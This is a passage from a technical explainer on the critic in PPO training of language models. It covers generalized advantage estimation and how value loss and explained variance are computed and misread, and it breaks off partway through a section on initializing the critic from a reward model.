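# Value loss and explained variance of the critic in PPO for language models

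## What the critic does in PPO for language models

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which a model acts, a reward measures how well it did, and an update makes the better actions more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI researchers soon applied it to language models. In that setting, PPO trains two networks together. The policy, or actor, is the language model. The critic is a second network that predicts how much reward the finished response will earn, given the prompt and the tokens written so far.

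Users of the finished model don't interact with the critic, but its predictions determine which tokens count as better than expected during training, so its errors directly affect the policy's updates. Practitioners usually monitor the critic through value loss, the mean squared difference between its predictions and their targets, and explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for.

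### A response as a series of decisions

Given a prompt $x$, the policy generates a response of $T$ tokens, $y_1,\dots,y_T$, usually ending with an end-of-sequence token. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus every token before position $t$, and the action is the token $y_t$ that the policy samples there. The next state is $s_t$ with $y_t$ appended, so in a single-turn task all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling.

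Nearly all the reward comes at the end of a response. In training from human feedback, a reward model (a network trained on human comparisons of responses) gives the whole response one score. On tasks with checkable answers, the score comes from a verifier, such as a program that compares the final answer with the known one and outputs 1 or 0. In both cases the earlier tokens get no score of their own, so PPO needs a way to estimate which of them helped.

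Human-feedback training usually adds a second ingredient. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted from the score a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The average of that log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is why the penalty is called the "KL penalty". It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are still meaningful. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the penalty can also be split by token, and implementations apply it at each one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, used this per-token penalty. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch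 and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a summarization run with $\beta = 0.05$, in which the reward model's score of 4.50 is placed on the end token and every other token receives only its small KL penalty.

So the critic in such a run predicts the reward model's score minus the penalties still to come, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The correct prediction depends on $\beta$, even with the same reward model and the same text. It also depends on length, because the expected penalty at each step is never negative, and so longer responses lose reward, as *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) observes. Many verifier-based runs switch the penalty off, and others put it in the policy's loss instead of the reward. In those runs the return is just the verifier's result.

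### Return, value, baseline, advantage

The return from token $t$ is the reward collected from there to the end,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k .$$

A discount $\gamma$ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. Language-model training normally sets $\gamma = 1$ because the goal is to optimize the whole response. With no KL penalty, $G_t$ is then the same at every token.

The true value of a prefix is the average return over many continuations sampled from the current policy, $V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t]$. Estimating this value by sampling would require many extra continuations for every prefix. The critic $V(s_t)$ instead predicts the value at every position in one forward pass.

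PPO uses these predictions because raw returns are a noisy training signal. The policy-gradient update multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, the direction that makes token $y_t$ more likely, by a measure of how good the outcome was. If that measure is the return, a correct answer to a trivial question reinforces its tokens as strongly as a correct answer to a very difficult one. Subtracting a baseline, which estimates the expected return, fixes this. The difference is the advantage, and its sign determines whether the update makes a token more or less likely.

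Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not need a critic. It samples several responses to one prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. If three of eight responses are correct, the baseline is 0.375 and every token of a correct response gets an advantage of 0.625. (The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation.) The group mean includes the response's own reward, which technically biases it, but *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that for a group of $K$ this only rescales the advantage by $(K-1)/K$ relative to a mean that leaves the response out. A more important limitation is that the group mean is the same at every token of a response, whereas a critic's prediction can fall at the token where a proof goes wrong.

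### From predictions to advantages

Compare two neighbouring predictions, with the reward in between, and you get the temporal-difference (TD) error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where the value after the last token is zero. If $V$ were the true value, $\delta_t$ would be exactly the advantage of token $y_t$. It isn't, so Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed adding up later TD errors too, with shrinking weights:

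$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

This is generalized advantage estimation, GAE. Set $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ and the sum telescopes. Each $V(s_{t+1})$ enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the ends survive:

$$\hat{A}_t = (r_t + \dots + r_T) - V(s_t) = G_t - V(s_t).$$

At $\lambda = 1$, then, the advantage is the observed return minus a single prediction. For $\lambda$ below 1, with $\gamma = 1$ and one reward $R$ at the end, collecting terms gives

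$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{T-t} R \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1} V(s_{t+l}) \;-\; V(s_t).$$

Some of the weight on the observed reward has moved to the critic's later predictions. Relying on later predictions in this way is called bootstrapping.

For example, suppose the prompt asks for 12 + 30, the response is "It", "is", "42" and an end token, and a verifier gives it a reward of 1. The critic predicts 0.4 before the first token, then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8 before the next three.

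| Token | $V(s_t)$ | $\delta_t$ | $\hat{A}_t$, λ = 1 | $\hat{A}_t$, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.533 |
| is | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.500 | 0.456 |
| 42 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.690 |
| end | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The λ = 1 column is 1 minus the prediction. Calculating the λ = 0.95 column backwards from the last token gives 0.2, then 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.69, then −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.69 = 0.456, and so on. The drop to 0.3 after "is" looks like a critic error, since nothing about that word makes 42 less likely. At λ = 1, the error affects only the token sampled from that state, "42", whose advantage comes out too large. At λ = 0.95, it also affects the advantages of the two tokens before. At λ = 0, the advantage would be $\delta_t$ alone, and training would lower the probability of "is" even though the answer is correct.

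With a KL penalty of 0.01 per token, the returns fall to 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and the λ = 1 advantages fall by the same amounts.

With λ = 0.95, the advantages depend much more on the critic's predictions at ordinary response lengths than in a four-token response. Huang and colleagues used this value on summaries of up to 53 tokens. In a summary of that length, the first token's advantage gives the final score a weight of $0.95^{52}$, about 7 percent, and the critic's predictions the other 93 percent. For a token a hundred tokens before the end of a longer response, the final score's weight is 0.6 percent.

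### Why a wrong critic is sometimes only a nuisance

At λ = 1 the critic can be badly wrong and the policy gradient still points the right way on average. The baseline's contribution to the expected gradient at a given state is

$$\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y\mid s)\, V(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid s) = V(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid s) = V(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the term is zero for any baseline $V(s)$ that does not depend on the token chosen at that state or on anything that follows from it.

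Suppose the policy picks token A or B with equal probability, and A always leads to reward 1 and B to 0. Let the single parameter be the log-odds of A, so the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With the correct baseline of 0.5, either sample gives an update of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.8, sampling A gives 0.1 and sampling B gives 0.4, which still average 0.25. A baseline of 5 gives −2 and 2.5, which have the same average, but now half of the individual updates have the wrong sign. So a bad critic at λ = 1 leaves the average update unchanged, but it can make individual updates noisier than they would be with no critic. *EVPO* (2026) proves that the critic reduces the variance when explained variance is positive and increases it when explained variance is negative.

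If λ is 0 in the same example, and the critic predicts 0.3 after A and 0.6 after B, the expected update is 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.075. Training then makes the good token less likely. More sampling doesn't help, because the later prediction depends on the token and so no longer cancels. Values of λ between 0 and 1 mix the two cases. Schulman and colleagues note in the GAE paper that λ below 1 introduces bias only when the value function is inaccurate. A critic in the middle of training is always inaccurate.

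A larger batch averages out noise but not bias, so PPO's advantage over GRPO should shrink as batch size grows. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared the two methods in more than 1,200 runs, including 96 with language models, on control tasks, mathematics and terminal agents. PPO generally did better at small batch sizes. At larger ones, GRPO often overtook PPO that bootstrapped heavily but only matched PPO that bootstrapped lightly. None of these tasks involved training on human feedback, though the argument about averaging doesn't depend on where the reward comes from.

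However, λ = 1 isn't always the best setting. Venkatraman and colleagues advise against low λ for language models and ran their main experiments at 1, but the policy's reward improved significantly when they tried λ ≈ 0.999888 on a set of verifier-scored reasoning puzzles. At that value, about 40 percent of the final reward reaches the first token of an 8,192-token response. The change added a little bias but usefully reduced variance.

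The unbiasedness proof also applies only to the plain policy gradient. PPO changes the update slightly, in a way that depends on the sign of the advantage.

### One training step

Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, lays out the loop in code. With a critic and a KL penalty it runs like this:

1. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts. The system stores the tokens and the log-probability of each.
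2. The reward model or verifier scores each finished response. A frozen reference model supplies the log-probabilities for the KL charges.
3. The critic predicts a value at every response token, and the system stores these old values.
4. GAE turns rewards and old values into advantages. The critic's targets are the advantages plus the old values, which at λ = 1 are simply the observed returns. (Some teams use one λ for the targets and another for the policy's advantages.)
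5. Over one or more passes through the batch, the critic reduces its squared error against the fixed targets, often with a clip on how far its predictions may usefully move, and the policy takes gradient steps on its own objective.

Then the system discards the batch and samples again from the new policy.

Step 3 uses the stored values because, if the critic trained on the batch first, its predictions would already reflect the returns they are compared with. In the extreme case described in the GAE paper, a critic that fits the batch perfectly makes every TD error zero, and the policy learns nothing. The critic and policy can be updated in either order as long as the advantages use the old predictions. *T1* (2026), a PPO system for long terminal tasks, trains the critic first in each step but uses the values from before that update to train the policy.

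Many implementations also whiten the advantages between steps 4 and 5 by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. This keeps the update size steady when rewards are uniformly high or low, but it can also change the sign of an advantage. If the four tokens in the table were the whole batch, whitening the λ = 1 column would give 0.53, 0, 1.07 and −1.60, and the update would make the end token less likely even though the response was correct. Real batches hold many thousands of tokens from good and bad responses, but a positive whitened advantage still means only that the original advantage was above the batch average, which can happen even when the result was worse than the critic predicted.

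The policy's objective, which it maximizes, is

$$\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\min\!\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

with $\varepsilon$ often 0.2. The ratio $\rho_t$ starts at 1 and moves as the policy takes steps on the same batch. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$, and one with a negative advantage stops below $1-\varepsilon$. With a single gradient step per batch the clip never acts and the unbiasedness argument holds as stated. With several, a baseline wrong enough to flip the sign also changes which side the clip cuts off, so even at λ = 1 some of the critic's error can get through as bias.

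### How people build the critic

The critic is usually a full copy of a language model with its output layer replaced by a scalar head, a small layer that produces one number per position instead of a probability for every word. T1's critic and policy have 122 billion parameters each, and the two alternate on the same hardware. The critic's weights may be initialized from the reward model or from the policy's initial weights.

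Keeping the critic as a separate model takes a lot of memory. Lambert estimates that with 7-billion-parameter models in 16-bit precision, the policy, critic, reference model and reward model each need about 14 GB, or about 56 GB in total before any optimizer state. To save memory, the policy and critic can share a trunk and differ only in their heads, which *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes as common. For this case, the original PPO paper combines the policy's objective and the critic's squared error into one loss, with a coefficient that sets their relative weight.

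When the critic shares a trunk with the policy, its gradients also update the weights that produce the text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used completely separate parameters for the critic because its updates could otherwise partially destroy the pretrained policy early in training. A bad critic with its own network can harm the policy only through the advantages, but one that shares a trunk can also harm it directly, so a run may deteriorate even while its advantages look reasonable.

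## How to compute and read value loss and explained variance

Value loss and explained variance (EV) both compare the critic's predictions with the returns that followed, but a critic can do well on one and badly on the other. Several common ways of computing them also produce numbers that are poor measures of the critic's performance.

### Definitions and a worked example

Take $N$ token positions from a batch. Position $i$ has an observed return $G_i$, a prediction $V_i$ and an error $e_i = G_i - V_i$. Then

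$$\text{value loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} e_i^2, \qquad \mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G-V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}.$$

The mean square of any set of numbers equals its variance plus its squared mean, so

$$\text{value loss} = \operatorname{Var}(e) + \bar e^{\,2} = (1-\mathrm{EV})\operatorname{Var}(G) + \bar e^{\,2}.$$

The residual variance, $\operatorname{Var}(e)$, enters both metrics. The squared average error enters only the value loss.

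Suppose a verifier scores eight responses 1 or 0, and we take one prediction from each.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The value loss is the mean squared error, 0.135. The errors average zero, so this is also their variance. The returns have variance 0.25, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.135/0.25 = 0.46.

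If we now add 0.3 to every prediction, every error falls by 0.3, but the errors are as spread out as before, so EV is still 0.46. The value loss rises by 0.3² to 0.225. R², a similar metric mentioned in the documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.explained variance score*, does account for systematic offsets. It is 1 minus the value loss divided by the variance of the returns, and here it drops from 0.46 to 0.10. Logging the mean error next to EV gives the same information and also shows the direction of the offset.

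The effect of the offset depends on whether the run whitens its advantages. At λ = 1, the error $e_i$ is the advantage before whitening, so the value loss is the mean squared advantage and the residual variance is the variance of the advantages. This is why Venkatraman and colleagues call EV a direct measure of how much advantage variance the critic removes. At an EV of 0.46, the advantages have 54 percent of the variance of the raw returns. If the run whitens its advantages, subtracting the batch mean also removes the offset. Otherwise, every advantage is 0.3 too low. The policy gradient is still right on average, but the offset makes the mean squared advantage, which drives the noise in the gradient, two-thirds larger without changing EV.

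### The zero point and the ceiling

Whether 0.46 is a good score depends on how predictable the returns are. To see this, split each return into the true value of the prefix and luck, meaning the effect of whatever the policy happened to sample afterwards: $G = V^\pi(s) + \epsilon$. Split the critic's prediction into the true value and an error: $V(s) = V^\pi(s) + \delta(s)$. In the notation of *EVPO*,

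- $P_B$ is the variance of the true values across the states in the batch,
- $P_A$ is the variance of the critic's error $\delta$,
- $R$ is the average variance of the luck $\epsilon$ (return noise here, not a reward).

Luck averages zero from every prefix, so the variance of the returns is $P_B + R$. The difference between return and prediction is $\epsilon - \delta$. If the critic's error is unrelated to the luck, its variance is $P_A + R$. Substituting both into the definition gives

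$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{P_A + R}{P_B + R} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + R}.$$

*EVPO* assumes that $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are independent. This assumption is harmless for predictions that the critic makes before it has trained on the returns in question, because the critic's error then depends only on the prefix, and the random variation in the return after a prefix averages zero whatever the error was.

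A critic that outputs the same number everywhere has an EV of 0, because its error varies exactly as much as the true values do, so $P_A = P_B$. A positive EV means the critic predicts the variation in returns better than a constant does. When EV is negative, the critic adds more noise than it removes, and *EVPO* switches to a different baseline. EV has no lower limit because $P_A$ can be arbitrarily large.

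The upper limit on EV is usually well below 1. A perfect critic has $P_A = 0$ and an EV of $P_B/(P_B+R)$. Suppose the policy solves half of the prompts 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. At the start of a response, the true values have variance 0.16 and the return noise is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so a perfect critic has an EV of 0.64. If the policy instead solves every prompt half of the time, $P_B$ is zero and a perfect critic has an EV of 0. An EV of 0.46 would be most of the possible 0.64 in the first case, but in the second it could only come from chance or a measurement error.

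Runs that sample several responses per prompt can estimate this ceiling without extra samples. The variance of the rewards within each group (dividing by $K-1$ for a group of $K$), averaged over prompts, estimates $R$ at the first token. The ceiling there is 1 minus the ratio of this estimate to the total variance of the rewards. The ceiling rises later in the response, as the text so far determines more of the outcome. Just before the end token of a maths answer, the reward may be fully determined, and a perfect critic would score close to 1. An EV pooled over all tokens mixes these easy positions with the hard early ones, so it helps to compute EV separately for early and late tokens.

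EV thresholds don't transfer between tasks because the ceiling on EV differs. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains language models to use tools and scores their final answers, compares ordinary PPO with a method that assigns credit by segments of a response. The segment method began to outperform PPO once EV on held-out trajectories passed 0.60. No critic could reach that threshold on a task with a ceiling of 0.5.

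Comparing critics on the same task is safer. Venkatraman and colleagues gave the critic extra information that the policy could not see, either the correct answer or, in one environment, the other responses to the same prompt and their rewards. EV was higher than for an ordinary critic in every environment. For a fixed policy, neither addition changes the chance of success from a given prefix, so the ceiling is the same and the ordinary critic must have been below it. (The policies in the two sets of runs had diverged by the time of the measurement, which could account for some of the gap.)

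Higher EV is better, although an influential training recipe says the opposite. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining the critic until value loss and explained variance both "attain sufficiently low values", and *VAPO* (2025), a later PPO system from the same company, repeats the phrase. Taken literally, the instruction would select a critic that predicts nothing, but it makes sense if "explained variance" there means the unexplained share, 1 − EV. The *Training Metrics* documentation for RLinf, another training framework, correctly states that an EV closer to 1 is better. Someone following the recipe should wait until the value loss stops falling and EV stops rising.

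### Why value loss does not compare across runs

The same split shows what the value loss is made of:

$$\text{value loss} = R + P_A + \bar e^{\,2}.$$

Training the critic can reduce only the last two terms. The return noise $R$ depends on the task and the policy, so a loss of 0.09 could come from a perfect critic on one task and a poor one on another.

Value loss also depends on the scale of the reward. *VAPO* contrasts reward models that output scores from about −4 to 4 with verifiers that output 0 or 1. Multiplying rewards and predictions by 8 multiplies the value loss by 64 and leaves EV unchanged. If the scale changes during a run, the loss curve reflects both that change and the critic's progress. *T1* avoids this in its terminal tasks by dividing the number of passed tests by 20 throughout training. Dividing by the largest count in each batch would have changed the scale of the critic's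 targets at every step.

Even with a fixed scale, the loss changes as the policy does. With 0/1 rewards and a success rate $p$, a critic that always predicts $p$ has a value loss of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50 percent and 0.09 at 90 percent. The loss can therefore fall by almost two-thirds while the critic learns only the new average. It can also rise without the critic getting worse, for example when the policy goes from failing nearly all of its prompts to solving half of them.

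Implementations also log different quantities under the same name. The code in verl, a widely used open-source library for this kind of training, multiplies the squared error by one half, so the worked example would appear as 0.0675. Yuan and colleagues include the same factor, while *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out. With value clipping on, verl and *T1* take the larger of a clipped and an unclipped squared error at each token, so the logged loss can exceed the true mean squared error. When the critic takes several gradient steps on a batch, the loss from the later steps comes from a critic already updated on that batch.

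When the reward in human-feedback training includes a KL penalty, both metrics should compare the critic's predictions with the penalized return. Comparing them with the reward model's raw score would count the expected penalties as critic error.

### Targets that contain the critic's own predictions

The most misleading mistake is to compute explained variance against the critic's training targets when λ is below 1. Each token's target then contains the critic's own predictions for later tokens, as Yuan and colleagues write out. verl's GAE function computes the targets as `returns = advantages + values`, and verl documents the `returns` argument of its value-loss function as "Ground-truth returns". That description is accurate at λ = 1 with no discount, but at λ = 0.95 the targets consist mostly of the critic's predictions, at least in a long response.

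As an extreme example of this problem, suppose every response has 1,000 tokens and its reward is a fair coin flip that nothing in the text predicts. A useless critic picks 0.2 or 0.8 at random for each response and outputs that number, $v$, at every token.

Against the true returns, the result is what it should be. The rewards have variance 0.25, the critic's random choice has variance 0.09, and the two are independent, so the residual variance is 0.34:

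$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{0.34}{0.25} = -0.36.$$

Now use the λ = 0.95 targets. For a token with $n$ more tokens after it, the target is

$$\lambda^{n} G + (1-\lambda^{n})\,v,$$

and the difference between target and prediction is $\lambda^n (G - v)$. At the last token this is the full error, but it shrinks quickly further back. Over the 1,000 positions, $\lambda^{2n}$ averages 0.0103, so the residual variance is 0.34 × 0.0103 ≈ 0.0035. The targets themselves still vary a lot, with a variance of about 0.090, but nearly all of that comes from the critic's own choice between 0.2 and 0.8. So

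$$\mathrm{EV} \approx 1 - \frac{0.0035}{0.090} \approx 0.96.$$

| Critic | EV, true returns | EV, λ = 0.95 targets | Loss, true returns | Loss, λ = 0.95 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.8 at random | −0.36 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.0035 |
| always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0026 |

The second row is the best possible critic for this task, since the true value is 0.5 everywhere, yet its EV against the λ targets is much lower than the other critic's. The value loss ranks the two critics correctly, but both losses are so small that either loss curve would look like a success.

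Computing both metrics against the sum of the observed rewards from each token to the end of the response fixes this, whatever λ the run uses for training. The sums take one pass of addition per response, from the last token to the first. Some systems already use these targets. Yuan and colleagues use λ = 1 for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the policy's advantages, so their targets are the observed returns. *T1* computes explained variance against GAE returns, which are also the observed returns because it uses λ = 1 throughout.

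Well before PPO became common for language models, *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) found a gap between how well value networks fit their targets and how well they predict returns. In agents trained on simulated control tasks, the value networks fit their GAE-based targets well. But a second value function, fitted to actual returns using five million state–action pairs from the current policy, gave gradient estimates with much lower variance as a baseline than the agents' own value networks did.

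### Predictions from after the update

EV, like the advantages, needs the critic's stored predictions, because after the update the critic has already trained on the returns. On the coin-flip task, where the ceiling is 0, a large critic that takes enough steps on 128 responses can memorize which ones succeeded and score close to 1. In terms of the identity, the critic's error is no longer independent of the luck. An EV clearly above the estimated ceiling is a good reason to check whether the critic had already trained on the returns.

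Stored predictions avoid the leak for new responses, but the critic may have already trained on the same prompts. If a run goes through its prompts several times, the critic can memorize which ones the policy tends to fail. This improves its predictions and reduces variance in training, but it won't help on unfamiliar prompts. *Knowing When to Ask* measures EV on held-out trajectories every 50 PPO steps, starting right after the critic's warmup. The current policy should generate new held-out trajectories for each measurement, because EV computed on an older policy's returns measures how well the critic predicts that older policy.

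### Pooling prompts or staying within one

A batch usually mixes easy and hard prompts, and a critic can get a high EV just by distinguishing between them. Suppose that, for the earlier prompts with success rates of 90 and 10 percent, the critic outputs each prompt's success rate plus noise with variance 0.04. The noise comes from the wording of the first sentence, which has no bearing on the outcome. Pooled over all prompts, the critic's EV after the first sentence is (0.16 − 0.04)/0.25 = 0.48. Within a single prompt, the true value at that point is constant, so $P_B$ is 0 and EV is −0.04/0.09 = −0.44.

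Both numbers are correct, but they use different baselines. The pooled EV compares the critic with one constant for the whole batch, and the within-prompt EV compares it with a separate constant for each prompt, which is close to GRPO's group mean. In this example, PPO's critic is more accurate than the batch average but less accurate than the group mean. A positive pooled EV therefore doesn't show that the critic is better than GRPO's baseline. *EVPO* defines its switching rule over responses to one prompt, but the EV curve it shows for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, covers all 128 responses in each batch.

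Within-prompt EV ignores any offset that is constant for a prompt, just as pooled EV ignores one that is constant for the batch. A critic that is 0.3 too high on one prompt and 0.3 too low on another gets the same within-prompt EV as it would without those offsets. At the first token, every response to a prompt has the same prediction, so within-prompt EV is exactly 0 there regardless of what the critic has learned, and it becomes informative only later in the response.

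This distinction probably matters more in human-feedback training. A reward model learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so its scores need not be on a common scale across prompts. If some prompts get high scores whatever the response, a critic can reach a high pooled EV by learning each prompt's typical score, without distinguishing good responses from bad ones. The EV measurements cited here come from tasks with automatic scoring, so they don't show how large this effect is.

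### Weighting by token or by response

The same critic can have quite different EVs depending on whether each response or each token gets equal weight, because responses differ in length. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt are correct, with a return of 1 and 100 tokens each, and the other half are wrong, with a return of 0 and 900 tokens each. The variance of the returns is 0.25 if responses are weighted equally. It is 0.09 if tokens are weighted equally, because 90 percent of the tokens have a return of 0.

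Giving each response equal weight introduces a bias if the weight is spread over all its tokens. For example, suppose half the responses to a prompt are correct, with a return of 1, and the other half are wrong, with a return of 0, and are nine times as long. The first token of a correct response then counts nine times as much as the first token of a wrong one. The weighted average return at the prompt is 0.9, so a critic that correctly predicts 0.5 appears to be 0.4 too low. If the training loss uses these weights, the critic will learn to predict 0.9. The bias arises because the weights depend on the response's length, which isn't known at the first token and carries information about the outcome. Weighting every token equally avoids this. Li and colleagues write the standard critic loss that way, and it is verl's default, although verl also offers averaging by response. Responses can be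 weighted equally without the bias by taking one prediction from each at the same position, such as the first or two-hundredth token, and leaving out those that ended earlier.

The token count also overstates the sample size. A batch of 128 responses with 1,000 tokens each has 128,000 predictions but only 128 outcomes. The random critic above, whose EV against true returns is −0.36, would show a positive EV in about one in five groups of eight responses, but almost never with 128 responses. *EVPO* gives no bound on this sampling error for its switching rule, which uses the responses to a single prompt. For a diagnostic, it makes sense to pool enough responses or to average the variances over several steps before taking their ratio.

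### Averaging over devices

Large runs split each batch across many devices. Computing EV on each device and averaging the results gives a biased estimate, as *T1* notes. In the worked example, if the first four responses are on one device and the last four on another, the EVs are 0.61 and 0.19, which average 0.40 instead of the 0.46 for the full batch. The bias can be much worse with an unlucky split. If all four correct responses land on one device, the returns there have no variance and EV is undefined.

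*T1* combines the variances across all devices before taking the ratio. Each device only has to report five totals: the number of tokens, the sum of the returns, the sum of the squared returns, the sum of the errors and the sum of the squared errors. These totals, added across devices, are enough to compute the exact EV, value loss and mean error for the whole batch.

### When the returns barely vary

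EV divides by the variance of the returns, so it becomes unstable when nearly every response succeeds or nearly every response fails. If all prompts are equally hard and the critic's predictions vary around the true success rate with variance 0.04, EV is −0.04/0.25 = −0.16 at a success rate of 50 percent and −0.04/0.0099, or about −4, at 99 percent. The critic adds the same amount of noise to the advantages in both cases. A sudden drop in EV can therefore mean either that the critic has got worse or that the policy has mastered the task, and plotting the variance of the returns next to EV makes these easy to tell apart.

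When the returns have zero variance, EV is undefined, and scikit-learn by default returns 1.0 if the predictions are perfect and 0.0 otherwise. A batch in which every answer was correct can therefore be logged with an EV of 0, as if the critic had only matched a constant baseline. It is better to leave such batches out of the curve.

Some tools also hide large negative values. The function in Ray's reinforcement-learning library replaces anything below −1 with −1, and the plots in *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cut the axis at the same point. One run in *T1* started with an untrained critic and an EV of −33.6, which means that the errors had almost 35 times the variance of the returns. With a floor at −1, a critic recovering from −33 to −2 produces the same flat line as one that isn't recovering. *EasyPPO* (2026) plots EV on a symmetric logarithmic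 axis instead, which keeps both the large negative swings and the range between 0 and 1 readable.

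## Choosing the critic's starting weights and warming it up

The critic's predictions affect the policy from the first update, before the run has trained the critic. Practitioners therefore start the critic from weights that are already useful, and many also train it for a while on responses from a frozen policy. This training is called critic warmup or value pretraining.

Lambert lists three sources for the critic's starting weights: the reward model, the language model from just before reinforcement learning with a new scalar head added to it, and a language model with re-initialized weights, which takes longer to converge. A fourth option is a critic from an earlier run.

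### How the reward model became the usual start

In human-feedback training, the reward model is the obvious choice for the critic's starting weights because it already takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number on the same scale as the returns. Stiennon and colleagues started their critic from the reward model in 2020, which was possible because their critic had its own network. Ziegler and colleagues had used one network for both the policy and the critic. On summarization, separate networks also reached a higher reward than a shared one.

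*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT, using one reward model with 6 billion parameters to initialize a critic of the same size. OpenAI used that critic design for policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Reward models with 175 billion parameters were less stable to train, which made them worse starting points for a critic, and they needed far more compute. A critic can therefore be much smaller than its policy, as long as both use the same tokenizer, because the critic has to output a value at each of the policy's tokens.

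The usual reason for starting the critic from the reward model, given by Huang and colleagues, is that it improves the first policy gradients and reduces the policy's drift over training. *OpenRLHF* (2024), an open-source training framework, lists this initialization among its tricks for stable PPO, along with freezing the policy at first to give the critic time to learn.

Direct tests of whether to start the critic from the reward model have given mixed results. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter dialogue model against a learned reward model, starting the critic either from the reward model or from the supervised policy with a random head. The runs converged to similar results and differed only in their early stability. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) compared the same two starts, also with a learned reward. The critic started from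 the reward model had a higher loss for the first few iterations, but after about 20 it had a lower loss and its policy earned more reward. Starting from the reward model may therefore help in human-feedback training, but it evidently isn't necessary.

Many verifier-based runs still start the critic from a reward model, even though the reward model no longer defines the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) tried both a general reward model and a preference-tuned language model as the starting point on grade-school maths problems, and its recipe uses the reward model. Some newer systems start the critic from the language model instead. *VASPO* (2026), a method that gives the critic access to reference solutions, puts a scalar head on the policy's weights, and *T1* began with a critic copied from its base model.

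### Why a reward model is a poor value model

A reward model learns to score finished responses. Its training loss depends only on its output at the end-of-sequence token, so nothing constrains its outputs at earlier tokens. The critic needs to be accurate at those earlier tokens too, where it should predict the score that the finished response will earn. For example, the first half of a good proof has a high value even though it would score poorly as a finished answer.

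Huang and colleagues print the outputs of a reward model over one short summary. The output is −4.87 after the first token and ranges from −4.47 to −7.04 over the next five. It is still −4.63 five tokens from the end, then rises to 0.65 at the end token, where the output is used as the summary's score. A critic initialized with this model's weights would start with the same outputs. At λ = 1 and with no KL penalty, the second token of this summary would get an advantage of 0.65 + 4.87, or about 5.5. For comparison, the validation-set scores from reward models of this size had a standard deviation of about 1.7.

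Suppose every response to a prompt earns a reward of 0.8. The correct prediction is then 0.8 at every token, and every advantage should be 0. But a critic just initialized from a reward model outputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 before the five tokens of a response.

| Token | Critic | Correct value | $\hat{A}_t$, λ = 1 | $\hat{A}_t$, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
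| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

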